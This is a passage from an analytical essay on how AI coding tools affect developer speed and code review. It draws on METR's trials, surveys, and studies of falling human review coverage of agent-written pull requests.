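The 9% also doesn't correspond exactly to checking. It includes cleaning up code, which developers do after they find something they don't like. It leaves out running tests and trying out the program, which the labels put in a separate category whether or not an AI wrote the code. Checking in the broad sense probably took more than 9% of the time, but developers also test code they have written themselves, so only part of that testing was extra work due to using AI.

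The labels may also explain some of the difference from the 22.4% in the Copilot study. Programmers in that study labelled their own sessions, so they could count time spent thinking about a suggestion. An outsider watching a recording can't always tell whether a developer is thinking about the AI's code or about something else.

Developers spent a lot of their review time on code they didn't keep. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations in Cursor, so if each generation took equally long to review, more than half of that time went to code they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it himself.

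All the developers said they had to modify the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they usually made major changes. 75% said they typically read every line of the AI code they included in their work, rather than skimming it or checking only its output. That is a high share, but their projects had strict standards and most of their changes went to another developer for review.

The developers might have saved time by checking less, but they would probably have spent some of it on corrections after review. They spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not. That difference could be due to chance, and Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between the two sets of pull requests.

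### What else slowed them down

The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the other ten. The five include low reliability, the cause most closely tied to checking.

Another explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects so well. They slowed down more on kinds of tasks they had done before and on tasks they could complete from memory. The AI helped more with unfamiliar work. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of the code, said the agent had no chance of doing better than him there.

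The size and complexity of the projects also seem to have caused problems for the AI, as did the amount of knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer gave the example of a line that he knew had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, but the model lacked that information.

The fifth possible cause of the slowdown is the developers' mistaken belief that they were working faster. They were free to ignore the AI, so they could have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism led them to use it too much.

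The evidence on the remaining causes is weaker. Some developers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than was productive, but those who said they used it as normal also slowed down. Lack of practice with Cursor is another possible cause. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including him brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

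METR found little sign that cheating or unfinished tasks caused the slowdown. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden, and the slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their assigned tasks.

### Why the developers thought they were faster

The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts correlated with the times they recorded at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They were also right about which tasks AI would help with most. They didn't slow down on the one-third of tasks where they expected the largest savings.

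The developers' error was specific to how much AI would help. They forecast an average of 106 minutes for tasks without AI and 87 minutes for tasks with it. The paper's overall average and unadjusted 34% difference imply that the tasks actually took about 100 minutes without AI and about 135 with it. Their forecasts for tasks without AI were therefore close on average, while tasks with AI took around 55% longer than they expected.

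The developers may have begun with a strong expectation and had little reason to change it. They worked on the tasks for about 30 hours each on average, yet their estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20%. The experts, who did none of the tasks, made a larger error in the same direction. This suggests that a belief in large savings was widespread in early 2025, and the developers could have held it whatever happened during the trial.

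The developers also couldn't observe the slowdown directly, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. They had to compare how long a task took with how long they imagined it would have taken otherwise. An average developer in the trial completed eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks varied a lot in length. If one developer's tasks varied as much as the whole group's forecasts did, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their two averages by about 36 minutes, which is more than the roughly 20 minutes that a 19% slowdown adds to a task of average length.

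This can't be the whole explanation, because the developers were recording their own times. They could have compared these with their forecasts and noticed that the tasks with AI kept taking longer than forecast. METR's outline for the exit interviews even included going through each developer's recorded data. But in the exit survey, developers gave a single overall figure for how much AI had changed their speed, and people can answer that from a general impression rather than from their records.

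That impression may have come partly from the work feeling easier. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they probably benefited from it in some way. Developers may remember easier work as taking less time, especially if they spent some of that time waiting. One said he looked at Twitter while the AI generated code. METR had the developers rate the effort of every task from 1 to 5, so it could test this explanation by checking whether those who found AI easiest to work with also overestimated their speed the most.

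Developers may also have given AI credit for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. If an agent adds tests and documentation to a small fix, the developer might compare the time spent with the time the larger job would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research organization, makes a similar point about estimates of the time engineers save with OpenAI's Codex. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something different, so the time needed to reproduce all their output by hand overstates the time they saved.

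In the trial, developers wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task when they could use AI, although a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.16). METR fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI, so developers couldn't switch tasks, but they could still do more within a task. Developers who said they had done so slowed down less than the others, so the extra work doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown. It could still have contributed to the belief that they were faster.

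The best-supported explanation is that developers relied on their expectations and had no visible comparison to check them against, since this also explains why the experts were wrong. Effort and extra output may also have contributed, but the trial did not test whether either changed what developers believed.

### Do developers misjudge their checking too?

METR's trial did not test how accurately developers report their checking, so any conclusion about this is an inference by analogy that depends on how similar reporting one's checking is to estimating one's speed.

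A developer who says AI saved them 20% of their time has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, while one who says they read every line only has to remember what they did. People should be better at remembering, so the fact that developers in the trial misjudged their speed is not a good reason to assume that most of the 75% who said they read every line were wrong.

Other survey questions are more like the one about speed. Sonar asked whether reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, so respondents had to compare two averages that they had probably never measured. Those who found reviewing AI code tedious might have overestimated the effort, just as the trial's developers may have underestimated time that felt easy.

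"I always check my code" falls somewhere in between. It describes actions, but developers may fill gaps in their memory with what they normally intend to do. The Copilot users who accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later could sincerely have said they check everything, even if they sometimes forgot. Developers can also get simple facts wrong, like the one who misreported his hours with Cursor.

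The trial gives no reason to expect an error of any particular size, so subtracting 39 percentage points from Sonar's 48%, for example, would be a mistake. The error could also go in either direction. Developers might overstate how much they check to look conscientious, or understate it because they forget dozens of quick checks.

The developers in the trial were wrong about the overall effect of AI but much better at ranking tasks. If checking is similar, a developer's view that they checked the billing change more carefully than the mock-up is probably more reliable than their estimate of how thoroughly they check in general. That would fit Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person.

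Researchers could test the analogy with recordings like METR's. They could ask developers how thoroughly they had read each piece of AI code, then compare the answers with how long the code was on the screen and how much of it the developer scrolled through. This would reveal the clearest overstatements, such as a developer claiming to have read every line of a 300-line change that was open for 20 seconds. It would not prove that a developer who had the code open for ten minutes read all of it.

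### The follow-up experiment

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the experiment's design.

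METR estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated that the new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR doesn't consider these good estimates of AI's effect on developers' speed at the time, mainly because the developers and tasks that AI would help most were often missing. More developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

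An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks they don't want to risk doing by hand. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take an hour by hand and three minutes less with AI, and two that each take five hours by hand and one hour with AI. AI would cut the total from 18 hours to 9.6, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

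Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers tend to give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they complete are unusually easy, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

This argument assumes that AI helps most on the tasks where developers expect it to, yet METR's trial had shown that their expectations could be badly wrong. However, the trial's developers were wrong about the size of the savings, not about which tasks would benefit most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the follow-up data, also supports METR. It estimated a saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The missing tasks were therefore probably ones where AI saved more than average,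 though perhaps not as much as the developers expected.

METR concludes that its estimates are likely too low and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. The 18% speedup covers only some of the original developers and a different selection of tasks, so the change from the earlier 19% slowdown is not a measured improvement of 37 points.

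### When the agent works and the developer does something else

Another problem in the follow-up was that some developers did something unrelated while the agent worked, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. This problem will matter more as agents work for longer.

Suppose the music school's developer spends 5 minutes asking an agent for a new report on refunds. The agent works for 40 minutes while the developer fixes a different program, and then the developer spends 20 minutes checking the report. The job would have taken 50 minutes by hand. With the agent, it took 65 minutes from start to finish, which is 30% longer, but only 25 minutes of the developer's active time, which is 50% less.

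Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The school may care about the 65 minutes if it is waiting for the report, while the developer's employer will probably care more about the 25. In the original trial, METR told developers to count only active time. That works if they focus on one task at a time, but it is harder to apply if the developer keeps glancing at the agent's progress while fixing the other program, because those glances are part of one task and slow down the other.

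Checking also takes a much larger share of the work in this example, 20 of the developer's 25 active minutes (80%), even though the whole job takes half as much of their time. The 9% from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how developers who delegate whole tasks divide their time now. A rising share could just mean that the agent has taken over most of the other work.

METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade developers to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would deter even more of those who rely on AI and require more participants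 to detect the same effect.

### Later estimates rely on people's own reports

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

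METR expected the speed figure to be higher. When AI makes a task quick, people may do it even if it isn't worth much. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of two days and truthfully report a large gain in speed, even though the project would have been nearly as good without the display.

METR doubts that even the figures for value are accurate. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the increase. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

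Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial was under way then, and its developers were taking longer with AI. Both results can be true, because they concern different people and value differs from speed. But the respondents' estimate may be unreliable, since they were looking back a year and the trial's developers misjudged their speed within weeks of finishing.

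The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people, using the same measure. The evidence for the gap between believed and measured speed thus comes from 16 developers using tools that are well out of date. Today's developers might overestimate their gains by less, because the gains are more obvious, or by more, because their expectations have also risen.

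Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code produced to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He relied on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Others at METR disagree with his estimate. It assumes that each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and someone would have to check the code to confirm this.

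*AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which Atlassian, a maker of project management software, questioned more than 1,500 software practitioners. About half (49%) said they spent four or more hours a week reviewing AI output, correcting prompts and doing related tasks. Four hours is 10% of a 40-hour week, close to the 9% in METR's recordings, but the survey question covered more than checking.

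In the same survey, 87% of developers said AI helped them ship work faster, but the share who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. The tools improved over that year, so the fall probably has more to do with who answered or what they had come to expect than with AI becoming less useful. Checking may also have used up some of the time developers saved on writing code. It isn't possible to tell from the figures which explanation is right, and a self-reported saving that drops so far in a year is hard to trust as a measure of time saved.

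Most of these figures also leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing code. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, a Harvard study of more than 700 companies found that pull requests took 49% longer to merge after the companies introduced agents. That is elapsed time, and a pull request may spend much of it waiting for a reviewer.

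## What happens to code review when agents write most of the pull requests?

A developer who produces more code with agents also makes more work for the colleagues who review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this effect at one company for 28 months. The company sells business software and gave its several hundred research and development staff unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

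The study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. Almost none had the label at the start of the period, and about 90% had it by the end. The researchers could not observe how the company applied the label, so "AI-authored" here may include both changes completed by an agent and code that developers wrote with a lot of AI help.

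The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its January to April 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Review coverage fell from 89% to 68%. During the study, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

### More human review, and more code without any

Coverage is a share of all pull requests, so it can fall while the number of pull requests covered rises. The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests at the end as at the start.

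| Per 100 original pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Humans at this company therefore reviewed about 211 pull requests for every 89 they had reviewed before, while the number that no human had reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The table assumes that the starting shares and the starting volume come from the same months, which isn't certain because He and colleagues measure the growth in volume from early 2025 but don't date the 89%. The main result would hold either way. Even if humans had reviewed every pull request in early 2025, the number they reviewed would still have more than doubled, from 100 to 211. The growth in reviews with comments is less certain, because at one point before June 2025 about 48% of merged pull requests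 had such a review. Starting from 48 instead of 39, the rise to 65 would be about a third instead of two-thirds.

By the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review and 16% had no automated review, so at least half of those without a human reviewer had an AI reviewer. How much protection that gives depends on whether AI reviewers catch what humans would have caught.

### Reviewers approved more without commenting more

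The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. A few people reviewed far more than everyone else, so He and colleagues prefer medians to averages here.

They also report that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure matches the growth in all pull requests divided by the growth in reviewers, so it seems to include pull requests that no human reviewed. Going by the table, the load from human-reviewed pull requests still rose substantially, by about 60% per reviewer, assuming each pull request had as many reviewers as before.

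A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read it carefully, and had nothing to add because the code was right or an AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems. But the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If reviewers had read the extra code as closely as before and found as much to say about it, their comments should have increased. Either the code gave them less to comment on or they read it less closely, and it's impossible to tell which from the company's records.

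Pull requests took longer to merge through 2025. At the worst point, one merged pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, though this figure improved in early 2026. Among pull requests where a human wrote a comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume rose sharply. This suggests that the company recovered its speed by sending a smaller share of its code through commented review.

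### Did reviewers skip the AI-authored code?

Review coverage fell while AI's share of the code rose, but reviewers don't appear to have been skipping AI-authored changes in particular. To test this, He and colleagues used a statistical model that in effect compares pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusts for size. After June 2025, AI-authored pull requests were 0.2 percentage points less likely than others to have a human review, which is not a detectable difference.

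This is compatible with the large fall in coverage. Suppose humans review 90% of a developer's pull requests in one month and 70% a year later, and the rates are the same with or without the AI label. Coverage has fallen by 20 points, but the label made no difference in either month. At this company, human review seems to have become rarer for everybody's code, partly because the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study.

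The result doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the fall in coverage. Most of the extra pull requests were AI-authored, and they took up time that reviewers could have spent on other code, including code written by hand. The comparison also has little data for the last months, when coverage was lowest, because by then only about one pull request in ten lacked the label.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found a similar pattern in reviewers' self-reports. Most said they trusted AI-authored pull requests less at first than human-authored ones, and they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. Yet they reported largely the same range of checks for both.

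AI-authored pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review and, once that review had started, took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. They also received about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of review, so He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging more with the code rather than sending it back more often. The reviews may also have taken longer because authors needed more time to answer questions about code they didn't write, or because the changes were more complex in ways that adjusting for size doesn't capture.

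### What merge and revert rates can miss

The company's quality measures stayed fairly steady. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others. Merging is a weak sign of quality, however, because a reviewer who stops looking for problems will merge more.

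Reverts are more informative because they come after the merge. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold in the same model.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix AI-authored changes after merging them. In the week after such a change was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request with a new feature. This suggests that these developers were more active in general, and there was no clear sign that they were fixing the AI-authored work.

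Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, much faster than pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for old bugs that developers now had time to deal with, or for new ones that AI had introduced, and the company's data don't show which. Some of the growth may not be real, because the researchers identified fixes mainly from titles, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

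None of these measures would detect the music school's refund mistake while it stayed hidden. If a colleague found the problem three months later, the repair still wouldn't count as a follow-up fix, because the researchers counted only fixes the same author made within two weeks. They also had no records of outages or customer complaints. They found evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out a slower one.

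The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and a firm with tighter budgets might see smaller changes. The study also did not randomly assign developers to use AI. The fall in coverage is a simple trend over time with no second company for comparison, so it is hard to separate the effects of the new volume, the automated reviewers and the change in approval policy. The label may favor safer changes, which adds some uncertainty. Records of AI use were also incomplete. Of 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools, 36 had at least one pull request with the label.

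### AI projects on GitHub

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a human other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

They detected AI use from traces that tools leave, such as a signature in a commit, an agent's own user account, or a standard prefix in a branch name (a branch is a separate line of work in the repository). By spring 2026, they found such traces in 17% of pull requests. The true share must be higher, because OpenAI's Codex leaves no trackable signature by default when developers run it from the command line, and combining several commits into one can erase other tools' signatures. The group "without detected AI use" therefore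 probably contains a lot of AI-written code.

Coverage in that group stayed near 80%, about the same as before agents were common. For pull requests with detected AI use, monthly coverage ranged from 62% to 79%. The median gap between the two groups was 8.1 percentage points.

That gap disappears when coverage is averaged differently. The 8.1 points come from pooling all the pull requests, so a repository with 1,000 counts ten times as much as one with 100. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated coverage for each repository and weighted it by the number of core contributors, so every core contributor counts about equally. By that measure, coverage in June 2026 was 78% with or without detected AI use.

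An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one project has 40 core contributors and 300 AI-authored pull requests, of which humans review 80%. Another has two contributors and 100 AI-authored pull requests, of which humans review 40%. Pooling the pull requests gives 280 reviewed out of 400, or 70%. Weighting by contributors gives about 78%, because the two-person project gets so little weight. The real gap likewise seems to come from repositories that merge many AI-authored pull requests per contributor and review a smaller share of them.

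Both averages are valid. The contributor-weighted one better describes a typical contributor's project, where AI-authored code seems to get reviewed about as often as other code. The pooled one is better for estimating how likely it is that somebody has reviewed a given AI-authored change, which I would argue matters more to anyone who depends on the code. The weighted figures are also less precise. The 95% interval for June's AI-authored pull requests is 73% to 82%, so the review rates for AI-authored and other code could still differ by a few points.

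Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of changed code. In early 2024, reviewed pull requests had about four inline comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate was 1.8 where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use and 1.4 where they did. The researchers take this decline as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

Much of that fall comes from longer pull requests, though. Their monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while its comments fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. That is a drop of roughly a quarter per pull request, compared with a half per line. AI-authored pull requests were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also had about 1.1 comments. The totals include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read, so the amount of code that needed a reader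 may have grown less than these figures suggest.

### Accounts with hundreds of pull requests

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group that they call fleet operators. Each account had at least 300 merged pull requests (more than three a day) in one of the quarters they studied. Humans reviewed only 20% of this group's merged pull requests in June 2026.

Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone and did not classify what the accounts submitted, so its review rate may not be the rate for autonomous agents. An account could reach 300 pull requests with a simple script that updates version numbers. Humans were already reviewing only about half of the group's pull requests in early 2024, when the researchers detected no AI use anywhere. Part of the later fall comes from a change in which repositories were active. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter,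 humans still reviewed 44% of the group's pull requests in June 2026.

These 42 accounts produced 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all groups, coverage fell from about 76% to 69%, but without these accounts it was about 77% in both periods. Almost the whole decline therefore comes from these few accounts, which merge a lot of code with little human review and may or may not be running agents.

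The counts follow the same pattern as those from He and colleagues' company. Merged pull requests with a human review rose from about 38,000 to about 100,000 a quarter, and those without one rose from about 12,000 to about 45,000. Some of that growth is because more repositories were active in 2026.

### Who counts as a reviewer?

Other studies of open source disagree about whether agents' pull requests get less review, largely because they count different things. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,860 GitHub repositories where both people and agents had opened pull requests. It recorded who took part in each discussion and averaged the results across projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted written comments in popular repositories.

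Each row of the table compares agent-authored or AI-authored pull requests with others from the same study. The rows come from different samples and dates, so comparisons within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows.

| What counts as human review | Agent or AI | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Formal review by someone other than the author (Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026) | 71% | 79% |
| Any human taking part, including the author (Agarwal and colleagues) | 66% | 70% |
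| A human besides the author taking part (Agarwal and colleagues) | 25% | 48% |
| A recorded comment from a human (Duma and colleagues) | 30% | 31% |

In the two rows from Agarwal and colleagues, the rate of independent review for agent-written pull requests depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who set the agent to work, only 25% had an independent human reviewer, about half the 48% rate for human-written ones. If the author is the agent, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the rate rises to 66%, higher than for human-written pull requests.

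The second view has some merit, since a developer who reads an agent's diff is looking at code they didn't write. But if they wrongly assumed that refunds work like cancellations when they wrote the request, they could read the code with the same assumption and approve it. A colleague might not share that assumption.

Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of merged agent-authored pull requests became more common over time, the opposite of what happened at the company. The share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-authored ones. The median time that agents' pull requests stayed open before merging rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

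This is encouraging, but in the 12% figure, a developer looking over their own agent's work counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues think most of the change comes from developers reviewing work they would previously have merged unreviewed, rather than from colleagues joining in. The open-source projects also had much more room to improve, since they were merging half of their agents' work without human review, while the company began with 89% reviewed.

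Projects also seem to choose what to leave unreviewed. Those that merged pull requests without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes. Being more careful with bug fixes makes sense, but leaving tests unreviewed is riskier than it looks if developers then rely on those tests to check the agent's other code.

Duma and colleagues found that people commented about as often on agents' pull requests as on other people's, but what they wrote differed greatly. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. Someone giving such an instruction may have read the code carefully or only glanced at the failed check.

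They treated every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, because they had no way to identify silent approvals. Counting in roughly the same way would have lowered the final review coverage at the company in He and colleagues' study from 68% to 21%. The same weakness affects Duma and colleagues' finding that 61% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests had no recorded review from either a human or an AI.

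### Which pull requests do maintainers accept?

Open-source maintainers reject many of the changes agents submit. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46% rejection rate for agents' bug fixes. Results for Claude Code look better. In a study of 567 pull requests written with it, described in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 84%. They merged 55% of those, or about 46% of all the submissions, without further changes. Even so, according to research summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), maintainers merged developers' Claude Code pull requests less often than the ones the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects.

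A rejection doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a mistake. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). In 36%, they found clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer saying that the change didn't work. Another 31% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive. The remaining 33% had no visible explanation. Counting every rejection as a mistake caught in review could therefore overstate what reviewers catch almost threefold.

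When reviewers do give reasons, they sometimes mention missing work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that maintainers reject AI-generated pull requests for incomplete implementation and inadequate testing more often than they reject other pull requests for those reasons.

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 agent-authored pull requests that maintainers had merged. In 79%, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. In 15%, a reviewer either corrected the code directly or gave feedback that the agent acted on. These changes commonly added missing tests or made the code follow the project's conventions. The remaining pull requests were unclear.

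Reviewers had intervened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent, but only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. This doesn't necessarily mean that Codex writes better code, because some developers review its work before they open the pull request, where researchers can't see it. Peralta and colleagues also think that projects using Copilot tend to have stricter review practices.

Reviewing AI-generated code may also take more back-and-forth in open source than at the company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at the company, perhaps because coworkers can settle questions in person or already agree on how the code should look.

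### Do reviewers relax as they get used to agents?

Even if the share of pull requests that get reviewed holds steady, each review could become less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. Reviews also took far longer to arrive, which the paper attributes to growing queues.

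The paper argues against the explanation that reviewers rightly approved more because agents improved. It found that experience predicted approval better than the date did, and that approval of human-authored pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) repeated the analysis with the date included for each reviewer and still found an effect of experience, although only 65% of reviewers showed it. Approval of human-authored pull requests had no clear trend in that study, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general.

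Experience and date are hard to separate, because everyone's later reviews come at later dates. The sample also averages only about 29 reviews per person, so each tenth is about three reviews. Reviewers may also learn something useful, such as which tasks an agent handles well. If they also prompt the agent, they could be approving more because they have learned to write better prompts.

The pattern fits the complacency suggested by Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where a few participants seemed to check less carefully after the agent had got a task right. But that experiment had planted mistakes, and these two studies did not. They show that experienced reviewers approve more of agents' code, but not whether those reviewers also miss more mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to check the approved changes for mistakes.

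## How much agent-written code do engineers at AI companies still read?

The companies that build coding agents also use them heavily, so their engineers' habits may be an early sign of how other teams will work. These companies publish figures on how much of their code AI writes and how often people step in, but those figures don't show how much of the code anyone reads. The figures are also self-reported by companies that sell the agents.

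### AI writes most of the code

In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a later Anthropic report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That falls within January's range, so the two figures don't show whether the share rose. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an interview in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave a figure of 80%, and a speech in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of Google's new code and engineers approved it.

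Of these statements, only Pichai's mentions a human check, and an engineer can approve code after barely looking at it. But engineers could also read every line an agent writes, so a high share of AI-written code doesn't by itself mean that people read less of the code.

The amount of code is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they used to. A reviewer who once needed half an hour to read what a colleague merged in a day would now need four hours. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be spending far more time on review, reading faster, or leaving more of the code to other people or tools.

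### What "leads" requires of the supervisor

Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The company had its own models rate the work on a scale from Epoch AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work "end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.

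Someone can supervise, correct and approve an agent's work without reading any code. Suppose the music school's developer asks for monthly totals that handle refunds, glances at the agent's progress, tells it to leave the layout of the statements alone, and approves the change because the sample account looks right, even though the totals still leave out refunds. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand the work.

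The 26% measures how much work people hand over to agents, and the share of code that nobody reads could be higher or lower. An agent would still have led a task if the developer had read the whole diff before approving it.

### Why interventions don't show who read the code

Anthropic's February study of Claude Code mostly covered customers, but one figure was about the company's own staff. They intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December.

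OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI concluded that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex work.

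People were clearly paying attention in those tasks, though perhaps not to the code. Like other telemetry, the count leaves out silent reading. Bodkin and colleagues also object that it doesn't separate people who understand the code from people who react to its output or failures.

If people intervened in 55 out of 100 successful tasks, the share of tasks in which somebody read the code could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. In those 55, people may have reacted only to failed runs, without reading the code. In the other 45, they may have read everything or nothing.

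The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, people may have given it better instructions at the start, or they may have stopped looking for mistakes. Review coverage would be more informative. He and colleagues calculated it for a business software company, and both AI companies presumably have the records to do the same.

Judging by OpenAI's other figures, its researchers probably don't watch most of what their agents do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but watch could therefore follow less than a third of it as it happened. Researchers could still read the results, since an agent may run for hours and change only 50 lines. But they increasingly run several agents at once, so they may have more finished work to read.

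### What staff say about their own habits

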